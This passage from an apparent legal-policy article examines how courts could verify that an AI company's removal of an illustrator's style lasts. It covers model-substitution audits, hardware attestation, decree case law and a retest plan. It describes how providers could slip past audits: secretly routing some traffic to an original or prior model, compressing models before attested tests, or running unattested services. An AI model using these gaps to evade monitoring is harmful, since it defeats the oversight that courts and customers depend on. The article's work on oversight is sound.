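A company may run several versions of a model at once for ordinary reasons. It might give free users a compressed version, leave business customers on an older one and try out a new one on 5% of its traffic. An expert who tests one version learns little about the others.

Resellers make it harder to show that a removal has lasted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 connections to named language models, sold by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a test that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. The researchers caution that such tests can't prove which model is answering, and that passing doesn't show that the reseller will use the same model later.

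A substitute that closely resembles the original is especially hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that trained classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model's answers from those of its eight-bit version. Asking the model what it was didn't help either. A statistical comparison of answers could detect some full substitutions, but became useless when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its words reveals more, but the auditor needs her own copy of the weights, and the provider may not disclose the probabilities.

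*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a better test that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor sends 200 requests, then runs the model the provider claims to use on her own computer to measure how unlikely it would be to give each answer. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the likelihood of all the answers, so she adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. She then counts the answers that still look out of place. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time and cost under 16 cents in fees.

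The test was poor at detecting a previous release of the same model. In one experiment that imitated ordinary use, it never detected that release at a 10% substitution rate, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. For removal orders, the most worrying substitute is the company's own model from before the removal, which may answer nearly every ordinary request the same way. An expert would do better to send requests on which the original and altered models are known to differ, such as requests for the illustrator's style by name.

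### Attesting the served model

Trusted hardware can tie an answer to a particular file of weights by signing a hash of the weights it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware also runs the auditor's tests and signs the result together with the hash. A customer can later check that the model answering her request is the one that got that result. The design allows the company to compress the model inside the hardware before the tests, so that the audit covers the compressed version.

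*Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal, explains how this could work for secret weights. A certificate links the hash of the weights to a tested property. The software that serves the model is public, so an outsider can check that it reports the correct hash.

Ansari looked at the largest providers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in September 2026 and found that none offered attested answers through its standard connection, although suitable chips are on sale. None offered zero-knowledge proofs of its answers either. Ansari thinks providers could comply with a requirement for hardware attestation within two or three years.

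Sources disagree about how practical it is to run a model in protected hardware. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights this way and lost less than 3% of its output speed under heavy use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run large models entirely in protected hardware, because of limited memory and the loss of speed. Both could be right, since Cai and colleagues' model fitted on one chip and the largest models need many.

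Attestation would expose a company that passed the audit with one model file and served another, if customers or a monitor checked the signatures. It wouldn't show whether the audited model still had the capability, or whether a search tool outside the protected hardware was supplying the illustrator's drawings. The company could also run a second service without attestation.

### How courts decide that compliance has lasted

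The simplest way to end an order is to set an expiration date, as the judgments against Microsoft and Google did. But the date doesn't depend on whether the company has complied, so the court had to extend parts of Microsoft's judgment.

A decree can instead require sustained compliance. The 2001 decree over the Los Angeles Police Department was due to end after five years, but only if the city had substantially complied for at least two. The city hadn't managed this by 2006, and the judge extended the decree for three more years.

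A party can ask the court to end or change an order early under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure if continuing to enforce it would no longer be fair. The US Supreme Court developed the main standards for deciding these requests in cases about schools and a jail.

In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), a school board under a desegregation order had returned to neighbourhood schools for younger children, and many of those schools were again almost entirely black or white. The Court held that such orders weren't meant to last forever. It told the trial judge to decide whether the board had complied in good faith since the order was made and had eliminated the effects of past discrimination as far as practicable.

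The rule that a party must show a significant change in circumstances comes from *Rufo*, decided a year later. The decree in that case promised single cells in a new jail in Boston, but the number of prisoners had grown and the sheriff wanted to put two in some cells. The Court added that any revision had to fit the change, and that a party ordinarily can't rely on events it expected when it agreed to the decree.

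*Horne v. Flores* (2009) was about Arizona's teaching of pupils learning English. Lower courts had focused on whether the state had increased its funding as ordered. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, told them to ask whether the state was now achieving the law's aim by other means. If the state had put a "durable remedy" in place, continuing to enforce the order would be improper.

### Do these standards suit AI products?

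*Rufo* fits AI products fairly well. A company that releases a new model every few months expects more releases when it signs a decree, so the next one shouldn't be an excuse to change the terms. A better reason would be that the illustrator had since licensed her style to the company.

When a court applies *Dowell*'s question about past compliance to an AI company, it should consider how many model releases the company's record covers, as well as how many years. A school district keeps mostly the same buildings and staff from one year to the next, but an AI company may replace its model three times in a year, and a retired model's record is weak evidence about its successor.

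The idea of a durable remedy is useful if the court applies it to the company's release process, because a model that passes today may be replaced within months. If the capability has returned in past models and the process has caught and fixed it several times, that is some evidence that the next model will lack it too. The court would still have to test the models themselves.

Courts also have reasons to be slower to end an order against an AI company. In *Dowell* and *Horne*, the Court wanted to return control to local and state governments, a reason that doesn't apply to a private company. The Constitution also continued to bind the Oklahoma school board after its order ended, but copyright law generally doesn't protect the illustrator's style, so if the decree ended, the company could probably start imitating her again immediately. The court should therefore be able to end supervision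 without ending the prohibition.

### A retest plan for the illustrator

Suppose the company has fixed the weakness on descriptions that its first test exposed. Judges now attribute 9% of its model's pictures to the illustrator when prompts use her name, and 14% when they only describe her style. The control model's figures are still 7% and 12%, and the permitted gap is still five percentage points. The plan could work like this:

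1. Baseline. Before the order takes effect, the expert tests the original, altered and control models with 1,600 pictures each per set of prompts, and runs a restoration test on the altered model. She tests each compressed version separately, and also tests the product with its search tools on. The company publishes a hash of every file it will serve. Xu and colleagues recommend declaring the period a removal must cover and the pass marks before anyone judges success, and the order should do both.
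2. New versions. The company can't release new weights, a new compressed version or a new tool that fetches images until the expert has repeated the tests, partly with fresh prompts. The control gets the same update without any of the illustrator's work, so that she can tell a returning capability from an ordinary side effect. Gulati and Wunder used a similar check, applying a routine update to their retrained model too.
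3. Random checks. Between releases, the expert tests the public product from ordinary paid accounts, on days that the company can't predict. She covers the app, the website and the connection for business customers.
4. Preserved copies. An independent custodian keeps an encrypted copy of each version, with its settings, software and release dates. If someone produces a suspicious picture in June and the company retires that version in July, the court can still run it.
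5. Ending supervision. Supervision ends after 24 months and eight releases in a row without a failure in the public product, if the latest version also passes a restoration test. A failure that the company fixes before release doesn't restart the count, because otherwise it would have a reason to hide failures.

With 1,600 independent pictures from each model, chance could easily move the measured gap by about two points either way. A gap of three points or less would therefore support a finding of compliance, and a gap of seven or more a finding of breach. If the gap fell between those values, the expert would need more pictures.

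The random checks can be smaller because they only need to detect a larger change. The original model produced the illustrator's style for 71% of prompts with her name. If the company secretly sent a tenth of requests to that model, the overall figure would rise from 9% to about 15%. An expert who took 200 pictures and raised an alarm at 26 or more in the illustrator's style would catch this about 83% of the time. If the company had sent no requests to the original model, the expert would still raise an alarm about 4% of the time, so an alarm should lead to a full test rather than straight to a penalty.

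How often an inspector checks also matters. If she has a 1 in 30 chance of checking on any given day, she has about a 13% chance of missing a two-month lapse and a 62% chance of missing a two-week one. Attested answers would remove most of that risk, because anyone could compare the model's hash with the approved list every day.

With invented results, the plan might go like this:

| Month | Event | Gap, her name | Gap, descriptions | Result |
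| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | 2 points | 2 points | Approved |
| 5 | Update on new photographs | 2 | 9 | Refused, then approved after repair |
| 9 | Four-bit version for phones | 12 | 10 | Refused; company uses eight bits, which passes |
| 14 | Random check of business connection | 33 | Not tested | Half the requests still reach the original model |

The lapse in month 14 restarts the count, so supervision can't end before month 38. The failures in months 5 and 9 don't count against the company, because no customer used those versions.

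Eight clean releases in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a release process that let the style through nearly a third of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. To rule out a failure rate of one release in 20 with the same confidence, the court would need 59 clean releases in a row, which would take almost 15 years at four a year. A court is unlikely to supervise an image model for that long over one illustrator's style. When supervision ends, the company should therefore have to keep testing each release and saving the results, and the illustrator should be able to reopen the case with a few suspicious pictures. The custodian would keep the copies for another year, or until any dispute about them is over.
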